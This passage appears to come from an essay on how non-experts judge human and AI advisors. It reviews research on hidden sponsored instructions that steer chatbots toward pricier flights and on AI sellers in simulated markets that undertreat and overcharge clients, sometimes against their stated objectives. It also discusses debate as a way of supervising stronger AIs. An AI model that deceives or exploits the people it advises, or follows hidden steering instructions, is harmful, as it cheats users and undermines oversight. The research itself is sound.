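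Users can sometimes defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which hidden instructions mentioned a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a table, the rate fell to 1.0%, and for two older OpenAI models it fell from 53% to zero. Anyone can compare two fares in a table, but a table of treatments for back pain would contain estimates of benefit and risk that the patient cannot check and that a biased model could distort.

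### Markets with AI sellers

A client can learn from labels and warnings that somebody has an interest. A seller using an AI could also publish the goal it has given the model. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this in the market described in the previous section, with costs of 2 and 6 and four sellers competing for four clients. Each market ran once, under verifiability, liability or neither rule. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that is now far behind current ones.

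Erlei ran four versions of the market:

- **AI sellers and AI clients.** He simulated 40 markets for each combination of the three settings and four objectives for the seller: none, its own payoff, fairness between seller and client, or the highest total payoff for both.
- **Human sellers and human clients.** About 300 people played each role.
- **AI sellers and human clients.** About 200 clients met each of three AI sellers. One had only the instructions, one also had data from AI markets, and one had data from human markets. All three had the objective of maximising the seller's payoff.
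- **Human sellers who could hand over to an AI, and human clients.** The sellers could let the AI set prices and choose treatments for them, and 610 clients decided whether to trade.

When AIs played both roles, no client traded in any market without liability, whatever the seller's objective. The sellers set their prices too high, and the clients would trade only if they would gain even with a selfish seller. With liability, every client traded. Without liability, human markets did much better than AI markets. About 65% of human clients traded when neither rule applied, and most sellers treated all their clients honestly, although roughly 30% intended to cheat at least one.

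Human clients were warier of AI sellers than of human ones. With neither rule, between 44% and 50% of clients traded with AI sellers, compared with 66% with human sellers. Their caution was justified, because the AI gave everyone the small treatment and charged the higher price. In the human market, four clients earned a total of 7.4 and their four sellers 3.2. With AI sellers that had only the instructions, the clients earned 3.6 and the sellers 5.2. The clients would have had 6.4 if none of them had traded.

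Under liability, as many clients traded with AI sellers as with human ones, but the AI sellers charged more. AI sellers earned 12.4, compared with 5.2 for human sellers, and clients' income fell from 10.1 with human sellers to 7.6 with AI sellers. Clients gained only from the AI that had data from earlier AI markets, and only under liability, because it set unusually low prices. People who sell advice therefore have a reason to use an AI even when their clients do worse, and a large majority of the human sellers let an AI take over when they could.

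### Showing clients the objective

In the version where human sellers could hand decisions to an AI, each seller took part in six markets. The AI always maximised the seller's payoff in three of them, and the seller could choose among the four objectives in the other three. A small majority chose an objective that also took account of the client, though many chose their own payoff. Some clients saw which objective each seller's AI had, while others saw only the prices and whether an AI had set them. The table shows the results with neither rule in force. Efficiency is the share of the highest possible total income that the group achieved.

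| Objective of the AI | Shown to clients? | Efficiency | Income per client | Income per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's choice | Yes | 0.74 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| The seller's choice | No | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the seller's payoff | Yes | 0.52 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the seller's payoff | No | 0.51 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Showing clients the objectives that sellers had chosen for their AIs raised efficiency from 0.52 to 0.74, about 60% of the gain from liability. Clients could then pick sellers whose AI took clients' interests into account. The share of clients who went to an AI with a selfish objective fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who went to one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. When the objectives stayed hidden, letting sellers choose them made no difference to efficiency.

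Disclosure also helped when every AI was selfish. Fewer clients traded when they knew this (56%, compared with 70% when they did not know), and those who did not trade avoided being cheated.

Disclosure worked here but not with the books or the bank's chatbot, for two possible reasons. Erlei's clients saw a plain statement of the goal and could choose another seller or none. They also decided before talking to a chatbot, so it could not have persuaded them. The experiments do not separate these explanations. If timing is the reason, a notice shown before a user chooses an advisor should help more than a label shown in the middle of a persuasive answer.

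### The same market with a newer model

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the simulations in March 2026 with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. AIs again played both roles. They ran 600 one-round markets, plus 16-round markets in which clients either could or could not recognise a seller from earlier rounds.

In a single round with neither rule, clients again avoided all sellers except those whose objective was to maximise the total payoff. Those sellers treated clients honestly but charged so little that they lost money. Liability again brought every client into the market.

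Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and nearly all clients were trading by about the fourth round, but the cheating continued. Sellers with no objective or a selfish one undertreated almost everyone with a big problem. Clients looked at how low the prices were and ignored the mark-ups, from which they could have seen what the seller stood to gain. On average, markets achieved about 31% of the possible gains when sellers were selfish, 83% when their objective was fairness and 88% when it was the total payoff.

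Reputation had mixed effects. When sellers had no stated objective and neither rule applied, recognising sellers raised the clients' total income from 103 to 184. When sellers had a selfish objective, recognising them lowered the clients' income from 160 to 55, well below the 102 they would have had by never trading. The clients kept going back to sellers who cheated them. A person who sends an AI agent to buy expert services cannot assume that the agent will learn from bad treatment.

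In both sets of simulations, a model without a stated objective cheated about as readily as a selfish one. This does not show that such a model would cheat a patient, because the instructions told it to find a strategy for a game between "Player A" and "Player B", and many people would also play to win under that description. But a business does not make its AI neutral just by not telling it to favour the business.

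### What would make the statement believable

In Erlei's experiment, the researcher guaranteed that the disclosed objective was the real one. The sellers did not know that clients might see it, so none of them chose a generous objective to attract customers. In an ordinary market, every seller would want to announce a generous objective. Erlei expects clients to treat such announcements as "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that a dishonest speaker can make as easily as an honest one.

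In the model, with neither rule, a seller whose AI really maximises the total payoff can charge 5 and give the right treatment. Her client then averages 10 − 5 = 5, and she averages 1. A seller who announces the same objective but secretly uses a selfish AI charges the same price and gives everyone the small treatment. She earns 5 − 2 = 3, and her client averages 5 − 5 = 0. Since staying away is worth 1.6 to the client, he should trade only if the announcement has at least a 32% chance of being true (0.32 × 5 = 1.6). If all sellers make the announcement, that chance is just the share of honest sellers, so he learns nothing from hearing it.

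Somebody else therefore has to check the statement and punish the seller if it is false. Lying earns the seller 2 more per client, so if an inspector catches one liar in 50, the penalty must be at least 100 for each client the liar served. An AI is easier to inspect than a surgeon in one respect, because an inspector can read the model's instructions and compare them with the published version, while a surgeon's motives leave no record.

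The text may still leave out most of what matters. A clinic can truthfully publish its instructions without knowing that the developer's training has biased the model. Similarly, outsiders can only partly check OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. They could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, and a consistent difference in the answers would count against the statement. But this comparison would not reveal a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone.

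### When the model does not pursue its objective

Even a complete and truthful statement of an AI's objective describes only what the seller asked for. In Erlei's simulations with verifiability, the AI with the fairness objective undertreated about half of the clients with a big problem. When it worked for human sellers, it charged 4 for the small treatment and 8 for the big one. At those prices, the big treatment would have left a client with a big problem and the seller with 2 each. The small treatment left the seller with 2 but the client with −4, which is unfair. A client who chose this seller for its stated objective would have been correctly informed, but would still have had about an even chance of being cheated if his problem was big.

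The selfish AI also behaved in a way that its objective doesn't explain. After receiving data from human markets, it posted the same prices of 4 and 8, at which the seller earns 2 from either treatment. These prices attracted 67% of human clients, about the same share as human sellers attracted. The AI then gave all of them the small treatment, although it gained nothing by doing so. This contradicts the theory's assumption that a seller who earns the same either way will be honest.

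An AI can also follow its objective and still be dishonest. Under liability, an AI that maximised the total payoff overcharged clients 92% of the time. Overcharging moves money from the client to the seller without changing the total, so the objective did not rule it out. The client would have had to notice what the stated goal left out, which takes some understanding of the market.

Erlei could find these lapses because he had assigned each client's problem himself and could compare it with the treatment. The clients saw only the prices and the stated objective before they chose, and could not have predicted the lapses from either.

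## What a novice can go by instead of expertise

A patient who knows what her surgeon gains from an operation still does not know whether his advice is right. If a second surgeon with nothing to gain advises against the operation, she has some reason to believe him, but he may be the worse doctor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice in her position can be justified in trusting one expert over another. He assumed that the novice lacks the time, money or ability to learn the subject before she has to decide.

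In this "novice/2-expert problem", two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and the novice has no opinion in the field that she would rely on. A spinal surgeon can judge a colleague by comparing his answers with her own. The novice is more like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. He did not see the crime, but he can find out who was there and whose eyesight is good. Goldman asked whether novices can run similar checks on experts.

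### Blind trust and default trust

John Hardwig, a philosopher who wrote on the problem in 1985 and 1991, held that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind. On his view, a patient can learn from her surgeon that she has a slipped disc, but she does not have the surgeon's reasons for believing it. As Goldman reads Hardwig, this leaves her without a rational justification for trusting the surgeon.

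Two other philosophers, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, treated trust as the default for testimony in general, so that only distrust needs a reason. Under Burge's "Acceptance Principle" of 1993, a person is entitled to accept what someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it. Foley argued in 1994 that people may reasonably let others influence them even without any special knowledge of how reliable those others are.

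Default trust cannot settle a disagreement, however. If one surgeon recommends an operation and another advises against it, the patient starts out entitled to believe each of them, but she cannot believe both. To choose between them, she has to learn something about the two surgeons or about what other people think. In Goldman's example, someone resting in a parked car with her eyes closed hears a man nearby describe the passing traffic. She has no reason to doubt him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. She can then tell that his descriptions are worthless without knowing anything about cars.

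He replies to Hardwig that even if the patient can't say why the operation should help, she may have grounds for thinking that the surgeon has good reasons, or better ones than his rival. The central question in the later debate is whether she can get such grounds without expertise.

### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. A statement is exoteric if she may be able to check it, now or later. The same statement can be esoteric or exoteric depending on who is judging it and when. "Without surgery you will be unable to climb stairs by June" is esoteric to the patient in March and exoteric in June. Goldman's own example is a solar eclipse, which only astronomers can predict but anyone on the spot can see.

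A statement can be esoteric either because the novice does not understand it, usually because of technical vocabulary, or because she understands it but cannot check it. A chatbot is very good at removing the first obstacle. It can explain that "foraminal stenosis" in her scan report means that the opening where a nerve leaves her spine is too narrow. Understanding this does not make her better able to tell whether it is true of her spine, or whether the narrowing causes her pain. She may feel like less of a novice, but Shekar and colleagues' participants could barely tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones, even though both were clear.

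### Five sources of evidence

Since most of an expert's argument is esoteric, Goldman looked for evidence about the experts themselves. He listed five sources:

1. **Arguments.** The novice follows the debate and notes which expert answers the other's objections, even if she cannot judge the answers. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority.
2. **Agreement.** She finds out how many other experts support each side, and whether they reached their views independently.
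3. **Appraisal by "meta-experts".** She looks up what people who assess experts think of these two, including their degrees and licences.
4. **Interests and biases.** She finds out what each expert stands to gain from the answer.
5. **Track records.** She finds out how often each expert has been right on earlier questions whose answers she can now check.

Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five, although novices can seldom get them. To illustrate the role of interests, he cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap could arise because companies sponsor research on drugs they expect to do well. Even so, a reader who cannot follow the research learns something from the sponsor's name. A bias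 shared by a whole field would be much harder for her to detect, and it would also make agreement among the field's members weaker evidence.

Later philosophers adapted this list, as Levy (2024) describes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. Elizabeth Anderson, writing in 2011 about voters who must judge policies based on science, gave more weight to credentials. She ranked them in a way that anyone can apply with a web search. A doctorate outranks a master's degree, an active researcher outranks someone who only has the doctorate, and major grants and awards count for still more. Alexander Guerrero (2017) was more cautious about what novices can observe. He warned that smooth rebuttals may show only that a speaker knows the issue and debates well, and that both sides of a dispute may have incentives that distort their views.

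Johnny Brennan (2020) thinks a novice should examine how she judges experts. He also recognizes that she may not know which experts are relevant to a question. For example, William Happer is a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan regards him as an outsider to climate science but asks how a novice would know that. Levy thinks the difficulty is worse than Brennan allows, because climate science needs physicists.

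### Levy's objection

Levy agrees that Goldman's five sources are the right ones and that people already use them. He doubts that novices can use them to decide whom to trust when they are really at a loss. His argument runs as follows:

1. A novice cannot judge the disputed question, so she uses the five sources to judge the experts instead.
2. In a dispute that lasts, both sides have something to offer under each heading. Each has fluent speakers, allies with doctorates and past successes, and each accuses the other of bias.
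3. To find out which side's evidence is genuine, she would have to know how the field works, such as which kinds of funding distort its research.
4. That knowledge takes expertise, which she lacks.
5. If she settles the dispute anyway, she makes an expert's judgement without being an expert, and her verdict is unreliable.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question outside their own field, as when a virologist decides whether a lockdown does more good than harm. They consider such judgements unreliable even though the expert is clever and well trained. Levy argues that a novice who chooses between experts does much the same thing with less preparation.

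He thinks a novice needs knowledge of the field to judge what agreement among its experts shows. People who reject mainstream climate science often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but blame groupthink. To answer them, a novice has to know how much climate scientists should rely on one another. Some reliance is normal in science. Papers sometimes have thousands of co-authors, who typically could not repeat one another's work, and biologists accept the theory of evolution partly on trust. Since the right amount of reliance differs between fields, a general idea of how science works is not enough to identify groupthink.

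According to Levy, novices in practice extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust people with degrees from them, and someone who trusts a rival set of institutions will trust the people those institutions endorse. Levy points out that neither the average Fox News viewer nor the average *New York Times* reader checks an expert's credentials. Both go by a caption or a short introduction and assume that the outlet chose well. Both may use the five sources conscientiously, so their use of them cannot show that one trusts well and the other badly, as Goldman had hoped it would.

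### A broken-down car and a lockdown

Levy's argument depends most on the claim that a novice needs expertise to apply the criteria, but that claim fails in some ordinary cases. A driver choosing between two mechanics can ask her neighbours whether the cars each one repaired ran again or broke down within a week. She can use this track record without knowing about engines or trusting any institution that certified the mechanics. Levy accepts that track records are useful here.

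The track record is much less useful when the same mechanic tells her that her brake pads need replacing, because new pads will work whether or not she needed them. She could ask how often her friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but her friends may drive differently. As Levy says, a fair comparison would need a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. The track record thus helps her with repairs that she could judge afterwards anyway, but is little help with maintenance, which is a credence good.

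A novice cannot use track records at all to judge the dispute over COVID-19 lockdowns, in which economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harm that lockdowns did to public health. The novice would have to know whose past advice turned out well, and experts still disagree about that. Levy illustrates the difficulty with the 2008 recession. One study attributed at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to the recession, and another attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries to it. But there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in a recession. Experts have not settled how recessions affect mortality, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count.

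*Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) recommends that non-experts suspend judgement when specialists in the same field disagree about the facts. In 2021, for example, a British advisory committee did not recommend COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. Watson holds that the two opinions cancel each other out until the experts settle the matter, and that it would be wrong to let a group of non-experts break the tie.

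A patient with two conflicting opinions about her back can suspend belief, but she still has to either have the operation or decline it. Watson's other example is more useful to her. In it, a surgeon recommends an operation that would probably reduce a patient's chronic pain but would stop her from travelling to see her grandchildren for six months. The surgeon knows more about the pain relief, but the patient is better placed to decide what those six months are worth, so she is not a novice on that part of the question.

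Levy also gives a general reason to expect the criteria to fail in long disputes: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now." This is plausible for climate change, which people have argued about for decades. It applies less well to a patient choosing between two surgeons, because nobody has compared those two for her before, and she may still find that one has lost his licence.

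### Starting from results she has seen

The best reply to Levy comes at the end of Goldman's paper. A novice can verify a few experts directly by results that anyone can see. If those experts trained others or vouch for them, she can infer that the others are probably competent too. She is still trusting people, as Levy says, but she bases that trust on results she has observed.

Suppose the patient's family doctor once diagnosed a stubborn rash when others had failed, and the treatment worked within days. The doctor now recommends a surgeon. The patient can rely on this only if the doctor is competent, can judge surgeons, and has judged this one carefully. If she is 90% sure of each step, given the steps before it, she can be about 73% sure of all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Levy would question the second step, because it takes some expertise to know whether a doctor who is good with rashes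 can recognise a good spinal surgeon. Goldman's method therefore works best when the chain is short and the skills at each end are similar.

Goldman also sets the novice an easier task than settling the dispute, which Levy thinks is impossible. The novice only has to be justified in giving one expert more credence than the other. Suppose that a sign, such as a better degree, identifies the better of two experts 60 times in 100. A novice who relies on it will do better than chance, even if she doesn't know why it works.

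Levy's strongest counterexample is a dispute in which somebody profits from misleading the novice. The tobacco industry spent heavily on research, partly to cultivate friendly experts and partly to draw attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. The friendly experts had genuine credentials. If a sign of expertise picks out the better expert only 40% of the time in such disputes and 60% of the time in others, a novice who meets both kinds equally often will be right 50% of the time by following it, which is no better than guessing. How much the criteria help depends on how many people around her are working to fake them.

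Levy would therefore rather change the environment in which novices get information than instruct the novices themselves. He compares their problem to that of buyers who could no longer rely on knowing the seller as societies grew larger and more anonymous. Governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed ways to guarantee quality and creditworthiness. Levy wants similar measures for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people, genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He admits that such measures could give governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse.

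Anderson also wants better surroundings, but for a different reason. She thinks people can already tell reliable experts from unreliable ones but are becoming less inclined to do so, and she proposes more dialogue across party lines. An experiment that reminds people to check experts' credentials and interests could help decide between the two views. If Anderson is right, the reminder should improve people's choices whichever institutions they trust, whereas if Levy is right, it should help mainly those who already trust reliable institutions. Levy argues from examples and does not report such a test.

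### Whether an AI is like an expert

Goldman defined an expert as someone with a large body of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. Philosophers dispute whether an AI has beliefs. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that AI systems are not experts because expertise requires understanding. They think a person who has properly learned to use such a system can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this agent can be an expert.

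Others think that people may trust an AI much as they trust a human expert. A common argument for this has four steps:

1. A layperson cannot follow a human expert's reasoning, so the expert is a "black box" to her.
2. She may trust the expert anyway.
3. An AI is also a black box to her.
4. So she may trust the AI in the same way.

Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the analogy between human experts and AI systems. She disputes that sharing some degree of opacity makes both black boxes, and that non-experts should give both the same blind trust. In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, she also objected to people "unscrupulously" presenting AI systems as able to make decisions and issue diagnoses.

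The four-step argument has a gap even for someone who has no view on what an AI is. The patient trusts her surgeon, even though she cannot follow his reasoning, because he trained for years, holds a licence and has colleagues who might notice his mistakes. A fortune teller's methods are just as opaque to her, so opacity alone is no reason for trust. Justifying the same trust in an AI would require showing that it has some equivalent of the training, the licence and the colleagues.

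*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, a paper from October 2026, identifies accountability as one thing an AI advisor may lack. It argues that depending on a human expert is acceptable because somebody in the community still has the understanding, and others can question that person, contest the answer and hold the person accountable. A patient can question a chatbot at length, but she cannot hold it accountable as she could a surgeon. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, concludes more strictly from this difference that only agents who can answer for their actions are proper objects of trust, so scientists can rely on an AI, as they might on a thermometer, but cannot trust it.

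Ortmann argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that an AI system's established reliability is enough to justify relying on it. The paper's example is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists don't need to trust it as they would a colleague, because they can compare its predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory. This works for proteins, but a patient has nothing measured to compare with a chatbot's advice about her operation. She would have to rely on someone else's tests of the chatbot, and on those tests resembling her case.

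Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that Boisseau has misread the analogy. Its purpose, they say, is to show that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, which does not require it to be an expert. They find her objections unsuccessful and suggest that an AI may be both an instrument and an expert. Duede (2022) had argued in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists' grounds for relying on deep learning, the method behind current AI, differ from both their grounds for relying on instruments and their grounds for trusting experts.

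Majszak and Sartori's narrower reading suits the novice better on this point, because the patient needs to know whether a chatbot is competent and honest about spines, not whether it understands them. Similarly, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, leave open whether AI systems have justified beliefs and ask for properties that others can verify, including demonstrable competence. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, likewise treats choosing among AI "pseudoexperts" as a counterpart of choosing among human experts.

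The patient can therefore ask Goldman's question about an AI, but she cannot assume the old evidence means the same thing. Even default trust may not extend to a chatbot. Goldman notes that Foley bases this trust partly on other people's similarity to oneself, and a chatbot is similar in fewer ways. Goldman himself suggests that children learn to trust speakers because they can see what a speaker is looking at, such as a toy under the piano, and so discover that people usually talk about things they know. A user never sees how a chatbot came to know something.

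## Judging an advisor by its arguments

Arguments are the first source of evidence on Goldman's list. A patient who asks a chatbot about her back operation can also ask for its reasons, and get as many as she wants. A novice can use an advisor's arguments in two ways, one of which is much less reliable when the advisor is a language model.

### Direct and indirect justification

Goldman calls a listener's justification direct when she has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. Suppose the AI argues that this operation relieves leg pain but not back pain, and that the patient's pain is in her back, so the operation will do little for her. She knows where her pain is, and she can see that the conclusion follows. But she lacks the expertise to check the claim about what the operation relieves, and the argument can't make her surer of the conclusion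 than she is of that claim.

In indirect justification, the listener infers from how two experts argue which one knows more. If one expert shows dialectical superiority by answering the other's objections, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that this expert has more expertise and is therefore more likely to be right.

Goldman treats quick and smooth replies as a much weaker sign. An expert may reply this way because they have already thought an objection through, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it, as in court cases. Levy's objection applies here too, since it may take expertise to tell a real answer from an empty one.

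### Why a good reply from a language model proves little

Indirect justification works only if experts who are wrong find it harder to answer objections. Suppose a surgeon has a convincing reply to 80% of objections when he is right and 40% when he is wrong. If his patient initially thinks he is equally likely to be right or wrong, one convincing reply raises the probability that he is right to 80/120, or 67%. Now suppose a language model has a convincing reply 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. From the same starting point, its reply raises the probability only to 95/185, or 51%. The model gives convincing replies more often than the surgeon, but they are very weak evidence that it is right because it gives them almost as often when it is wrong.

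These numbers are invented, but a language model can argue for either side equally easily. For *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write four sentences for each side of several everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. The model wrote about trust and integrity when it argued for keeping the promise, but when it argued for breaking it, it wrote about a "fair market opportunity" and predicted that the uncle would understand. A reader who saw only one of these texts couldn't tell from it that the model could produce the other just as easily.

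### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues then tested whether such reasons affect what people think. In their main experiment, 663 people in the UK judged a dilemma on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. They talked to an AI about other problems, and then it advised them on the dilemma, always recommending the selfish option. One group saw good reasons for this. Another saw no reasons, just the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the facts. A third group saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

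The good reasons persuaded people no more than the bare recommendation, which moved judgements about 7 points towards the selfish option. The absurd reasons moved judgements about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire and treat it with caution. They conclude that people follow an AI's recommendation if it "seems good enough", meaning nothing in it looks obviously wrong.

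The laptop dilemma should have suited direct justification, since anyone can judge whether $100 is worth a broken promise. Participants may already have thought of the reasons themselves, which would explain why the reasons added nothing, but not why the recommendation alone influenced them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that advice influenced people whether or not an argument came with it.

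People did not use indirect evidence either. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, half of the 490 participants first saw the AI give useless advice, such as telling someone whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily "interpretive dance sessions". These participants rated the AI far lower than the others did, but the sensible advice it gave next persuaded both groups about equally.

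An advisor can also seem convincing without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI, with another person or not at all. They found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and it gave more facts and reasons. Donations were about the same in all three groups.

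### Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

Moral dilemmas and donations have no agreed right answer, so these experiments cannot show whether arguments make people more accurate. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam instead. Their 125 participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

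| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Seeing the full reasoning made people more willing to accept right answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. Only seeing arguments for and against the answer noticeably reduced how often people accepted wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop amounts to about seven answers and could easily be chance.

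In a study by Palod and colleagues, displayed reasoning raised participants' overall accuracy from 54% to 60%, and from 47% to 59% on problems they said they could not solve. The researchers' description of it as persuasive but not informative is therefore too harsh. But participants could not tell when the reasoning was helping them. When they rated it as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and their judgments were correct 56% of the time. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and their judgments were correct 67% of the time.

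*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a larger benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, and those who also saw an AI-written explanation corrected 47.5%. Agreement with right answers rose from 62.5% to 89.2%. People still missed more than half of the mistakes, but this is much better than the result for the engineering problems. Explanations probably helped more here because an LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text of the question, whereas checking a physics solution also requires knowing some physics.

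A chatbot may not have reached its answer by the reasoning it displays. Users often see only a summary of that reasoning, or a label such as "evaluating". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such text resembles a person thinking a problem through, so readers may mistake it for a sign of understanding and defer to it. The paper argues for discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all. Its argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and the LSAT results count against such a broad rule. The origin of the steps matters less if a reader can check them herself.

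### Two AIs argue before a judge

Showing people both sides resembles an older proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training AIs through a game in which two AIs answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. Each AI tries only to win. The proposal relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly.

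One of their examples, with smaller numbers, shows how a debate can expose a lie that the judge could not have found alone. A debater claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Her opponent asks how many there are in each half of the range. The true numbers are 95 up to 500 and 73 above it, so if her two figures add up to 170, at least one must be false. The opponent picks a false one and asks for the same breakdown of that half. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime, without counting the primes himself.

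In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can settle. A judge who can only check a single answer is limited to problems whose solutions are quick to verify, a class called NP. Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. They apply this result to human debate only as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and real debaters are not perfect. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that when the question is, for example, which of two immigration policies is better, a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer.

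### What judges learned from debates

Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single advisor argues for one answer. They typically make the advisor argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of only one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2024. In the first, by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped the judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. In the second, by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters had no such advantage, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered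 the question directly. Some of the benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

In these experiments, judges did worse with a single advisor than with a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many of the judges' errors with a human advisor arose because the advisor had obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisors and became less accurate as a result. A more capable advisor is therefore more dangerous to a novice if it argues for a wrong answer and nobody opposes it.

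Two newer experiments measured how accurate people were before and after hearing the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. They recruited 507 people across five versions of the experiment. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, argued both sides.

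| | Before debate | After debate | Before a single advisor | After a single advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific and technological topics | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, but a single advisor did not. The gain on the scientific topics looks large partly because that group started below 50%, the score that guessing would give, and its final score is not far above that. The judges' confidence was a better guide to accuracy than the confidence of Shekar and colleagues' participants, who were just as confident when they were wrong. In the versions with debate between AIs and discussion between people, judges whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

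In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study with 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

When an AI was the judge, debate helped some models and harmed others. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped in three pairs, where the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic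 was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judges tended to summarise the criticism rather than check it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism provided most of the benefit.

A novice may fail Elasky and colleagues' second condition because she can't check what the critic says. She can test a claim that a program fails on a particular input by running through that input, but she has no similar way to test a claim that the AI has misread a patient's scan.

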